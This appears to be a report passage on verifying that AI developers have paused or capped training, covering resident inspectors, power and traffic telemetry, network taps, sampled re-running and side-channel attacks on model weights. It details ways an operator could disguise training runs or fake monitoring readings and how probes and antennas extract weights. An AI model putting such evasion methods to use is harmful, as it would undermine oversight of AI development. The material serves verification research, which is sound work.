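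Even an account that only lets an inspector query a model carries some risk, because each answer reveals a little about the weights. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of some OpenAI models, although experts disagree about how much further such methods could go. An internal coding assistant may be a more immediate problem. If it can read all of a company's code, its answers may include code that the user is not supposed to see. An inspector could learn an algorithmic secret this way without trying to.

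Developers can limit these risks by giving inspectors only the access their task requires. RAND's 2024 report notes that most people who use a model never need to read its full weights, so a developer can provide an interface that lets them run the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Inspectors checking for hidden training would rarely need more than this, and often would not need to run the model at all.

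In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* took this approach much further. It presents a design for data centers that run finished models and are meant to meet SL5. The design divides the computer system into isolated parts, restricts physical access, and uses data diodes, which are links that carry information in only one direction. According to the paper, proven technologies are sufficient to start building now.

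This design would partly suit a developer that had stopped training. Its software is fixed, which matters less when no new models are coming. But it also limits outside connections, which would be a serious drawback for a company with millions of customers. RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Resident inspectors would create another difficulty, because they would have to enter a building whose security depends partly on letting few people in.

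Other guidance is at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), as a first public draft in July. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which builds on RAND's highest security level, is in its first revision. A developer that had to admit inspectors soon would have few settled rules to follow.

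### What a year on site adds

The claim about human senses concerns an inspector who "physically steps into a data center". A resident inspector does so every working day, so even a small daily risk accumulates. Suppose an inspector has a 1 percent chance each day of seeing or hearing something sensitive by accident. The chance that this happens at least once is about 5 percent over a five-day visit (1 − 0.99^5) and about 92 percent over 250 working days (1 − 0.99^250).

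The 1 percent is invented, and the daily risk would change over time. It might fall if the developer moved its screens after the first incident and taught its staff to be careful, or rise because people find it hard to stay on guard for a year against someone they see every day.

Friendship makes this harder. A technician who would refuse to answer a stranger's question may complain to a friend over lunch about a method that did not work. This is a leak even if the inspector is not a spy, and both of them may be unaware that the detail is secret. Foreign intelligence services have also sought long-term romantic relationships with people who have access to information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a duty to report relationships among the measures for stopping routine operations by leading intelligence agencies.

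A resident inspector can also combine observations that would mean little to a visitor. After a year, an inspector would know how long broken cameras usually go unrepaired, which alarms the guards ignore and who holds doors open for colleagues. Deliveries of new equipment, changes in cooling and the arrival of particular specialists might together suggest that the developer had found a better way to run its models. The developer would struggle to prevent this by reviewing what it shows inspectors each day, because no single day's observations would look like a leak.

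Inspectors will still know what they learned on site after they leave. Former employees often do not recognize that something they know is a trade secret, and the same is likely true of former inspectors when their governments or later employers ask about their time on site. The harm from a disclosure depends on how long the information stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A halt on training would probably lengthen these periods, since other developers would run fewer of the experiments that might lead them to the same discovery.

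One possible response is to replace inspectors regularly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend rotating staff in sensitive jobs because it limits long periods of unsupervised access and because a replacement may notice what the previous person was hiding. But rotating inspectors also increases the number of people who have been inside the site. If a site has four resident inspectors and replaces them every six months, 40 people rather than four will have worked there after five years. Rotation would help protect algorithmic secrets, which inspectors are more likely to learn through long acquaintance with the staff. It could weaken the site's defenses, however, because each new inspector needs only a few weeks to learn where the doors, cameras and guards are.

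## What inspectors must see to confirm that training has stopped

An inspector needs to learn very little about the developer's work to confirm that a data center is off. Confirming that the chips are being used only to serve customers is harder. The published designs differ mainly in how they would confirm this without showing anyone the developer's code or weights.

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions: whether the chips did the work their operator declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the chips also did anything undeclared, and whether the operator has other chips elsewhere. A cheater has to evade only one of these checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it. Inspectors at a declared site can help with the first three questions, but they can do little to find chips hidden elsewhere, however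 much they see at the site. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse extra access if the only argument for it is that a secret data center might exist.

### Eight kinds of evidence

The table runs from the least to the most revealing evidence, judged by how much information about the developer's work each check draws on.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | What it discloses |
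|---|---|---|---|
| Building power and cooling | The chips are off, or roughly how hard they are working | What running chips compute | The size of the site and its busy hours |
| Chip counts and seals | The declared chips are present and nobody has moved or opened them | What they compute, and whether other chips exist | Inventory and building layout |
| Cabling between chips | Groups of chips cannot exchange enough data for a large training run | Training inside one group, and hidden links | Network design |
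| Traffic volumes | The groups stay below an agreed limit | Training that needs little communication | Customer demand and the times when models load |
| Job logs | The operator's account covers nearly all the available chip time | Whether the account is true | Customers, projects and research schedules |
| Commitments to workload records | Nobody has altered the records since a given date | Whether the records were true to begin with | Almost nothing beyond their number and timing |
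| Sampled re-running in a sealed environment | The sampled records are true, so few of the others can be false | Work that left no record, and very rare violations | An agreed answer, plus anything the environment leaks |
| Code and weights | What a program does, including which methods it uses | Whether the chips ran that program and no other | The developer's most valuable secrets |

As the last column shows, more detailed records do not always reveal more to an inspector. An inspector who reads job logs learns about customers and projects, but one who holds cryptographic commitments to far more detailed records learns almost nothing, because a commitment fixes the records' content without revealing it. Most recent designs use this property to let machines process a great deal of information while people see very little.

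### Power, seals and cables

A chip that draws no power cannot train a model, so a power meter can be nearly enough to confirm that a site that is supposed to be off is not training. A meter is much less useful at a site in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could run its training 20 percent slower to make it resemble inference, and would probably accept the slowdown. They suggest giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm that the chips are running inference while recording their power draw. Afterward, the inspector would compare only the power readings. This would protect weights fairly well, but it would protect algorithmic secrets less well because the inspector could remember them. The inspector would also probably have to return whenever the software changed.

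Inspectors can verify limits on cabling without such access. During training, many copies of a model work on different data and must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the weights that each copy computes. Copies that answer customers don't need to communicate with one another. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the networking equipment visually and then leave cameras to monitor it.

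*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data a group of chips must exchange with the outside in training and in serving customers, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is about 1.3 terabytes. If a training step takes ten seconds, each group has to send and receive a total of about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving customers might produce 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which is about 1.4 megabytes per second for the whole group. Customers would not notice a cap of 10 megabytes per second, but under that cap a group would need about 37 hours to send the gradients from a single ten-second training step.

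The gap is so large that the meter does not have to be precise, but its readings must be genuine. In the software that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested on four chips, the operator controlled all the measurements and could easily have faked them. Inspectors would want a physical limit that they could see, or a meter that the operator could not reach.

Some kinds of training also need much less communication between chips. Developers can train copies of a model separately and combine them only occasionally, or adjust only a small fraction of the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, and generating the attempts takes most of the computing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a developer might generate the attempts on monitored chips, where they would count as inference, and calculate the updates at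 a small hidden site.

### Logs and fingerprints of the work

Job logs address some of these gaps by listing what each chip did. At a large site, the logs have to account for almost all of the chips' time. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the operator can explain 98 percent of their time. In the unexplained 2 percent, the chips running at full speed could still perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in a year, or 60 times the limit above which the draft treaty bans a training run.

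The logs also have to be true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips themselves record part of the evidence. At random times, a chip's built-in control software would copy the weights in its memory to the developer's storage and keep a hash of them, a short code that anyone can recompute from the same data but that can't be turned back into the data. The developer would also store a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. If inspectors later found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to exactly the weights that were hashed.

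Inspectors would need to examine only some of the chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and uses about 4,000 of them for a year-long training run. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, a chip involved in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one from the past 30 days. A chip picked at random then has about a 3.8 percent chance of exposing the run, and inspectors who examined about 60 chips over the year would have a 90 percent chance of catching it. Smaller runs are harder to find. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's, a model from 2020, inspectors would have to examine more than 24,000 chips a year.

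Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, would be enough to detect a training run of 10^25 operations hidden anywhere among ten million chips worldwide. They would not have to enter the data centers. The developer could remove the storage drives from a chosen server and send the rest of the server to a neutral site, where inspectors would check the serial number, read the hashes and look for tampering. This would protect the data center's defenses better than any form of residence.

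The plan's weakness is that it relies on security features inside the chips, which many older chips lack. Shavit would have to exempt some other chips because nobody has a reliable way to tell training from work such as climate modeling. Baker and colleagues doubt that current features would stop a government. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop, and 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies, including confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic, so the technology is good enough for parties that mostly trust each other, but rival states might have to replace millions of chips before they could rely on it.

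### One design from end to end

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid this problem by leaving the AI chips alone and recording what passes through the cables. The design, a working draft from MIRI, is meant for two governments that trust neither each other nor each other's electronics. One customer's question would pass through it as follows:

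1. The question enters a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the answer leaves over the same link. A network tap, which copies passing traffic, sits on that link.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash and signs it. It handles every kind of data in the same way and does not interpret the contents.
3. The signed hashes leave through a glass fiber that splits in two. One branch leads to the inspectors. The other leads back to the developer, who recomputes the hashes and so confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
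4. The developer keeps the readable traffic, known as the plaintext, and writes a list of what each stretch of hashes stands for.
5. At any later time, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and send their choice over a one-way link to a sealed environment inside the developer's building.
6. The developer supplies the matching plaintext. At least three sets of computers receive it, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each set checks the plaintext against the hashes, runs the declared model on the same question again, compares the answers and tests whether the work was allowed.
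7. If the computers agree, they release an answer in an agreed form, and both sides receive identical copies.

If the plaintext is missing or does not match its hash, the developer fails the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so somebody has to investigate. If the three sets of computers produce different results, nothing leaves the environment until the parties find out why.

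The system contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Cankaya considers such a processor close to impossible, because a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip's chemistry, where even an electron microscope would probably miss it. The two sides only need to agree on simple parts such as fiber splitters, in which two strands of glass touch. An inspector can examine these splitters under a microscope.

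Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the tap in more detail. They concede that a tap at the edge of a data center makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but does not directly prevent the work itself. If a developer secretly trained a new model and put it into service, its answers would not match those of the declared model. But the developer could leave the new model in storage, or an employee could carry it out on a drive.

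The first possibility requires checking the chips' memory. A device controlled by the inspectors could fill the memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it back at short notice, which would show that no room was left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a group's fast memory and hours for its disks. The check would reveal nothing about the developer's work, since the inspectors would read back only their own random data.

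The second possibility requires human monitoring. In Cankaya's design, somebody continuously watches who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, the tap cables and the outer perimeter. Inspectors also check random samples of the splitters and other simple parts for tampering. The system therefore keeps inspectors away from code and weights, but they learn the building and its defenses thoroughly. Cankaya lists corrupting inspectors and guards as one way a hostile government could steal secrets, and suggests using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

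### Why a few hundred checks can be enough

The computers in the sealed environment would open only a tiny share of the records. If a fraction f of all records is false, a record picked at random is true with probability 1 − f, and k random picks are all true with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
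|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Inspectors need about 3/f checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation that affects a fraction f of the records. If it affects 1 percent of them, inspectors need about 300 checks, whether the developer has a million records or a trillion, as long as the checks cover only a small part of the total.

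How small f has to be depends on the agreement. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example could reach 10^24 operations in under three hours, which is about 0.03 percent of what they could do in a year. If every record represents the same amount of computing, inspectors would need about 9,500 checks over the year, or 26 a day, to have a 95 percent chance of catching a single training run of that size. A machine could easily do that many checks, but it would be a lot of work for people.

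The method works only if the developer commits to the records before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will choose. Otherwise, the developer could repair those records and leave the rest false. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a prototype from November, follows this order for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The program drew ten steps at random after the record was sealed. Seven passed, and it stopped at the eighth. By then it had re-run 34 steps, because it also had to check some of the steps before the ones it drew.

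Checking a false record must also reveal that it is false. If half of the false records pass inspection, 300 checks will catch a violation that affects 1 percent of records only 78 percent of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar scheme for customers who pay a company to train a model for them. In that scheme, hashes show whether the company has changed its stored data, but only repeating the computation shows whether it did the work honestly.

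True records must also pass, which is difficult because computers round numbers, and the same model can give slightly different results on different chips or when it handles more requests at once. If one true record in a thousand failed for such reasons, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms. Each would start an investigation, and the investigators would ask to see more. An unreliable test may therefore put a developer's secrets at greater risk than a thorough one. Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding, such as the chip type, software version and number of requests in each batch, so that the computers can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly.

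Sampling also protects customers, because nearly all of their conversations stay in the developer's storage. It does not protect the weights in the same way, because repeating even one answer requires copying all of them into the sealed environment.

### What the sealed environment can leak

The sealed environment is an information barrier, which processes secret data and releases only an agreed answer. Researchers in nuclear arms control developed such barriers because detailed radiation measurements of a warhead could reveal its design. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that analyzes the measurements on simple hardware that both sides can inspect and shows inspectors only whether the object passed.

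An AI version would be much harder to build than a warhead barrier, which runs a small program to answer one fixed question. The AI version would have to run very large models on complicated processors and accept new software as the rules change. According to Cankaya, three decades of nuclear research have produced no electronics that both sides trust except extremely simple chips. This is why the AI version would use three sets of computers that check one another.

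Baker and colleagues describe another arrangement, a small "trusted cluster" with two layers of security. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers. The developer's side controls the room around them, blocks stray signals and makes sure nobody leaves with a storage device. The developer then has to rely on its own walls and searches, as it already does in its data centers.

Each pass or fail result can reveal one bit of information, so inspectors who could write their own questions would need only 256 well-chosen ones to learn a 256-bit encryption key stored in the environment. A series of 300 checks would be more than enough. If the inspectors can ask only whether a randomly chosen record is true, a developer that complies will pass every time, and they will learn nothing else.

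The developer therefore needs some control over the questions as well as the length of the answers. But Baker and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests in advance can prepare for them. They suggest that both sides approve a program that limits the tests, for example by allowing them to run a model but not to read individual weights.

A dishonest computer could also leak information by failing on purpose, since the inspectors would notice that no answer had come out. Each failure could pass on one bit, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. The limit would have to be strict, because the computers in the environment work directly on weights and customer data. But the environment may fill only three server racks, so the developer can guard it much more heavily than the rest of the building.

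Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the environment unnecessary. They let the developer prove mathematically that a model produced a certain answer without revealing the weights. The proofs take a lot of computing, but proving only a sample of the answers keeps the amount manageable. Cankaya starts from a published system that needs 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 of a site's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's work was false. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects the same assurance to take ten times as many chips.

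However, standard versions of these proofs reveal the model's architecture, which may itself be an algorithmic secret. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes sampled proofs for models with up to 70 billion parameters, also points out that a proof that a model gives a certain answer is not evidence that the developer's chips ran that computation earlier. Faster proofs would not solve this problem, so inspectors would still need the taps, or something like them, to connect the proof to the chips.

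### What exists in late 2026

Anyone can buy the simplest parts, such as power meters, cameras, seals, fiber splitters and network taps. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its traffic. Cankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier and would be harder to tap.

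Commercial taps are made for owners who trust their own equipment. A tap for two hostile governments was still a design in June 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Traffic limits, sampled re-running and zero-knowledge proofs work in small experiments. Shavit's software for saving weights and the sealed environment with three sets of computers are only proposals. Cankaya's draft leaves open basic questions, such as how to install the equipment securely and supply it with power.

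A government that wanted inspections now would have good tools for the first three rungs of the ladder and rough ones for the fourth. It could also read job logs or demand to see code, since neither requires new technology. But it would lack tools that let inspectors check detailed records without learning what is in them.

### Three promises and the access they require

Inspectors can confirm a full shutdown without seeing model weights or code. They need to see that the chips draw no power, that the seals are intact and that nobody has taken chips elsewhere. The developer could remove every storage drive before the inspectors arrive, leaving little to steal except knowledge of the building itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes shutdown the fallback wherever the available methods cannot show that chips are doing only permitted work. But customers lose the service during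 a shutdown, and Scher and Thiergart consider it suitable mainly for emergencies and transitions.

If the developer stops training but keeps serving customers, what inspectors must see depends on what counts as training. They can rule out most large conventional training runs by limiting cabling and network traffic, again without seeing weights or code. To detect fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a run small enough to fit inside one group of chips, they need a sample of the developer's computations to be re-run in a sealed machine. The weights and code must enter that machine, but no inspector has to read them.

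This second kind of check is easier during a halt than at a company that is still developing models. On the first day, the developer could commit to the weights of every model in service, and every answer sampled afterward would have to come from one of those models. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a new model was acceptable, because any new model would be a violation. The check would not cover everything that a halt might be meant to prevent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a capable enough model could carry out forbidden research while doing only permitted inference, and inspectors would then have to find out what people were using it for.

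A cap on the scale of training is the hardest of the three promises to verify. Permitted and forbidden runs use the same cables and produce the same kind of traffic, so the lower rows of the ladder are little help once a site is allowed to train at all. Inspectors also have to know where each model came from, because a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Shavit's transcripts could reveal such splitting, and a sealed machine could add up the operations without showing anyone the code.

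That works if the cap concerns only the amount of computing. If it also restricts training methods, as the draft treaty does, a person or an AI system has to understand the code and every later change to it. An AI system in the sealed environment might eventually do this, but Cankaya lists whether it could resist deliberate deception as an unsolved problem. Until then, a human inspector would have to read the code. A developer that cares most about its algorithmic secrets may therefore find it safer to stop training than to continue under a cap.

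## Experiments on what power, radio and traffic measurements reveal

Researchers have used fast instruments close to a chip to recover parts of a model's design, some of its weights and words it was generating. Experiments suggest that slow readings of a whole building's power use are largely harmless. Proposals for inspection often treat telemetry, the automatic measurement of running equipment, as a harmless alternative to showing anyone code or weights. The risk to a developer depends more on where inspectors put the instrument and how fast it takes readings than on whether they may measure power at all.

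### Telling training from inference

AI chips contain counters that report quantities such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second on nine Nvidia chip models, including the H100, H200 and B200 used in data centers. A program trained on the readings distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy over 1,404 runs. The program had no access to model weights, training data or code, and Rahman and Tajdari describe the readings as privacy-preserving.

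Built-in power readouts can expose some algorithmic secrets. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) lists earlier attacks that used such readouts in Intel and Nvidia products to recover a model's architecture, layer types and other design choices.

The operator could also fake the counters' readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that special hardware prevents this. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list both tampering and leaks of the chip owner's secrets among the open problems for such hardware.

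Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 instead of the counters, and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, their program distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the weights.

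An operator cannot easily disguise these readings without changing the work itself, and the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But the probe has to sit beside the chip, and they think the regulator would probably have to monitor it continuously on site, so getting more trustworthy readings means bringing inspectors closer to the hardware. The 97 percent figure may also be too optimistic for a working service, because the inference recordings covered processing prompts but not generating answers.

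### What a probe at the chip can recover

Thieves can use the same physical effects that help inspectors. In their 2019 CSI NN project, Batina and colleagues worked out the structure of a neural network on a microcontroller, a very small processor, from the processor's power use and radio emissions, according to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026).

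In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two Nvidia Jetson devices, which contain small graphics processors for products such as cameras and drones. They placed a radio probe at the chip while it processed known inputs. Ten days of recording on the older device yielded 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network with millions of parameters. One day on the newer device yielded 316 parameters.

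After the recording, each weight took five or six minutes to calculate. At six minutes each, one process would need about 40 days to calculate the small network's 9,564 parameters, and 11 million years for a model with a trillion. Many computers could share the work, so the time required is a weaker protection than these figures suggest. Horvath and colleagues thought they lacked the resources to extract even the whole small network, but that a government or a wealthy company would have enough.

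The attacks have since improved. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) targeted the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI chips and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on a Jetson. It typically needed a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer, compared with up to 20 million in BarraCUDA.

A probe can also threaten customer data. Alhalawani and colleagues held one against the circuit board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a hand-sized computer, while the computer ran a language model with one billion parameters. They could tell with 97.2 percent accuracy which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was producing. For words they had not used to prepare the attack, the right token was among their top 100 guesses in 67 percent of cases, out of about 128,000 possible tokens. They also reconstructed the rough meaning of users'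 prompts.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The processor ran at a fixed speed, the model repeated a chosen word on request, and a timing signal helped the researchers line up their recordings. Measurements from a server that answers many customers at once would be much harder to interpret.

### Antennas and encrypted traffic

Some attacks require no physical contact with the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack to recover the architecture of models running on five consumer graphics cards. The attack worked from up to six meters away, even through walls. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0 percent accuracy, but they did not recover the weights.

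Evidence that weights can be recovered from a distance is much weaker. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna one meter from a consumer graphics card, with glass in between, while the card ran a one-billion-parameter language model. They assumed they already knew seven neighboring weights and tried to find the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth out of 5,106 candidates in three attempts. They say the attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

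Encrypted network traffic can still leak information because encryption does not hide the size and timing of messages. Microsoft's Whisper Leak (2025), by McDonald and Bar Or, used message size and timing to infer what people were asking chatbots about, according to Alhalawani and colleagues. An inspector who received detailed traffic records could try the same method from anywhere. Records of only the total traffic per minute for a large group of chips would combine many conversations and reveal much less.

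Timing also matters for the network taps in Cankaya's low-trust system, which send inspectors hashes instead of readable traffic. If a tap sent a hash for every message, inspectors would learn when each was sent. It could instead send one hash at fixed intervals, covering all traffic since the previous hash, but inspectors would then have to re-run more computation to check a single hash.

### From one chip to thousands

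A data center is a harder target than a single chip in a laboratory because its servers combine requests from many customers, spread large models over several chips and stand among other machines that produce similar signals. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expect that attacking a data-center chip would be more expensive and might require several probes, because such a chip has many more processing blocks than a Jetson. However, processing inputs in parallel may provide only limited protection. When their newer Jetson processed 16 inputs at a time instead of one, the number of recordings the attack needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000.

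Measuring the whole building protects secrets better than measuring individual chips. If N chips fluctuate independently, their combined fluctuation grows roughly with the square root of N, but if they fluctuate in step, it grows with N. Across 10,000 chips, a shared rhythm therefore becomes 10,000 times as strong, while unrelated fluctuations become only about 100 times as strong. A building meter thus shows the shared rhythm clearly but hides most of what individual chips are doing.

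The power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second, because the chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange gradients. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated what a meter outside the operator's control would record. With two or more readings a second, their program found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of recordings without a large run. These figures are predictions, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility and invented the simulated inference load themselves.

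A building meter can still reveal some information about the work inside. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who measured power in a commercial cloud could distinguish the processing of prompts from the generation of answers. Their measurements ranged from single chips to whole racks or rows. Power readings can also expose the length of a training step, which depends on the model's size and how the developer arranges its chips. If the developer had stopped training, a meter would still show when its customers were busiest.

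An inspector with an instrument beside a server would not have to separate one chip's signal from thousands of others. A resident inspector could record for months, and the inspector's government could practice on an identical chip. The attacks on weights require known inputs, and inspectors would have these if they were allowed to submit test questions. A company that had fine-tuned a public model would face an additional risk, because a thief might need only the small set of weights the company had changed. The IAPS study concludes, from expert opinion rather than tests, that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels.

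### How slow a meter can be

The experiments used very different instruments. The table compares how often each took a reading and what researchers learned from it.

| Instrument | Readings per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a Jetson, Horvath and colleagues | 20 billion | Individual weights |
| Antenna near a graphics card, Xiao and colleagues' first test | 8 million | Boundaries between a model's layers |
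| Current probe on one H200, Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | Training, inference and other work told apart, 97% accuracy |
| The same recordings, thinned out | 38,000 | The same, 95% accuracy |
| Nine counters in each chip, Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | Training told from other work, 98% accuracy |
| Simulated building meter, Kimpson and colleagues | 2 | Nearly all undisguised training runs found |
| The same simulated meter | 1 | 33% of undisguised training runs found |

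Detecting training took far fewer readings than recovering weights did. A low sampling rate also caps how much information can leak. Two 12-bit readings a second add up to about 95 megabytes in a year, which is far too little for a large model's weights but enough for a training recipe.

The building meter can't be slowed much further. At one reading a second, it misses most training because training's rhythm repeats about once a second. In the simulation, a half-second average still found 94 percent of runs, but a one-second average found only 32 percent because it blends the high and low parts of each cycle. Rahman and Tajdari's counters can be slower because they provide nine different measurements for every chip, which also give inspectors more detail about the developer's work.

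Releasing the readings late would protect information that is useful only briefly, such as when the site is under strain, but would not stop anyone from analyzing the recordings afterward. None of these experiments tested a delay. Even one day could be too long, because a site with 100,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit for a training run in under three hours. A sealed computer could reduce this problem by analyzing the readings immediately and releasing only an alarm.

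A delay would add to the time needed to detect a disguised run. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most successful disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. The program still caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. A small model trained with this disguise on a real chip needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

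An operator with enough money could instead install batteries that smooth the power draw before it reaches the meter. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this. Inspectors would have to examine the electrical equipment to rule out such batteries, and would learn more about the building's weak points in the process.

Telemetry would also produce false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the half-minute recordings that contained no training. At that rate, about 3,000 chips at a site with 100,000 would look suspicious at any moment. Longer observation might clear many of them, but some permitted work, such as processing large batches of documents, can also have a regular rhythm. The operator might then have to show job logs to explain it.

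### Tests of verification equipment and defenses

Equipment that could give inspectors answers without exposing secrets is at an early stage of development. In May 2026, two nonprofits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for the AViD workshop on verifying AI development. According to FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that re-runs a model's answers despite the small differences that chips introduce, and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the hardware's physical properties.

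Participants thought the coarseness of power sensors might be an advantage between rival states, because a sensor that records little detail can leak little. Confidential computing is weak against physical attacks and does not yet suit the largest models. Many of the approaches were not ready to deploy at scale.

MIRI's study of side channels covers ways to block unwanted signals in existing data centers. It surveys published work and was produced in a three-week research sprint. Nobody has built the design it proposes. It mainly addresses the risk that an operator hides transmitters in the servers to send data around the network taps. The transmission speeds it reports are mostly other laboratories' measurements. Ordinary computer memory has sent 300,000 bits per second by radio at close range, and 100,000 through a concrete wall. Ultrasound has carried 17 million bits per second through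 six centimeters of steel. These speeds are for deliberate transmission, so they do not show how much an eavesdropper could learn from an unaltered server.

The defense relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate C at which a channel can carry information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the width of the frequency band, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. MIRI would do this by weakening the signal with metal enclosures and adding noise with jammers. Filters on the power cables would remove fast fluctuations but should let through the once-a-second rhythm of training, which a building meter could still detect.

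MIRI estimates that the materials for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, excluding guards and inspections. That is at most about 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden devices could cost tens of millions of dollars.

The enclosures would also protect the developer from an inspector with an antenna outside them. But MIRI's design puts one of the inspecting side's antennas inside, aimed at the racks, to detect hidden transmitters. Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures with an antenna much farther from the hardware than that, so a developer would have good reason to insist that a sealed computer process the signal and release only an alarm.

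A developer would want to know exactly what an antenna beside its chips can pick up. Researchers at the AViD workshop suggested open-source sensor designs, which both sides could examine to confirm that a device transmits only what they agreed to. MIRI would instead keep the sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that a cheater could never be sure of avoiding detection. A developer would find it hard to accept such a sensor near its chips.

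A possible compromise is to disclose the instrument but keep secret the program that analyzes its readings. When Rahman and Tajdari gave a simulated cheater full knowledge of their program, some disguises escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After they retrained the program on other disguises of this kind, it detected 43 to 87 percent of those it had not seen. Knowing the program therefore helps a cheater, while the developer mainly needs to know what the instrument records and where the readings go.

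## Resident inspectors at missile plants, 1988 to 2001

Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived at a Soviet missile plant, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, owned by a private company, Hercules. The Soviet inspectors and their Russian successors stayed for almost 13 years. In 1990, American and Soviet officials quarreled over what the American inspectors' X-ray machine at the Soviet plant's gate might reveal and who would store its recordings. The Utah inspections are the closest precedent for resident inspectors at an AI developer, because a rival state's inspectors spent years watching a working business with secrets of its own. No loss of secrets through these inspectors is publicly known. But neither country's team could enter the plant it watched, whereas many proposals for AI data centers would let inspectors inside.

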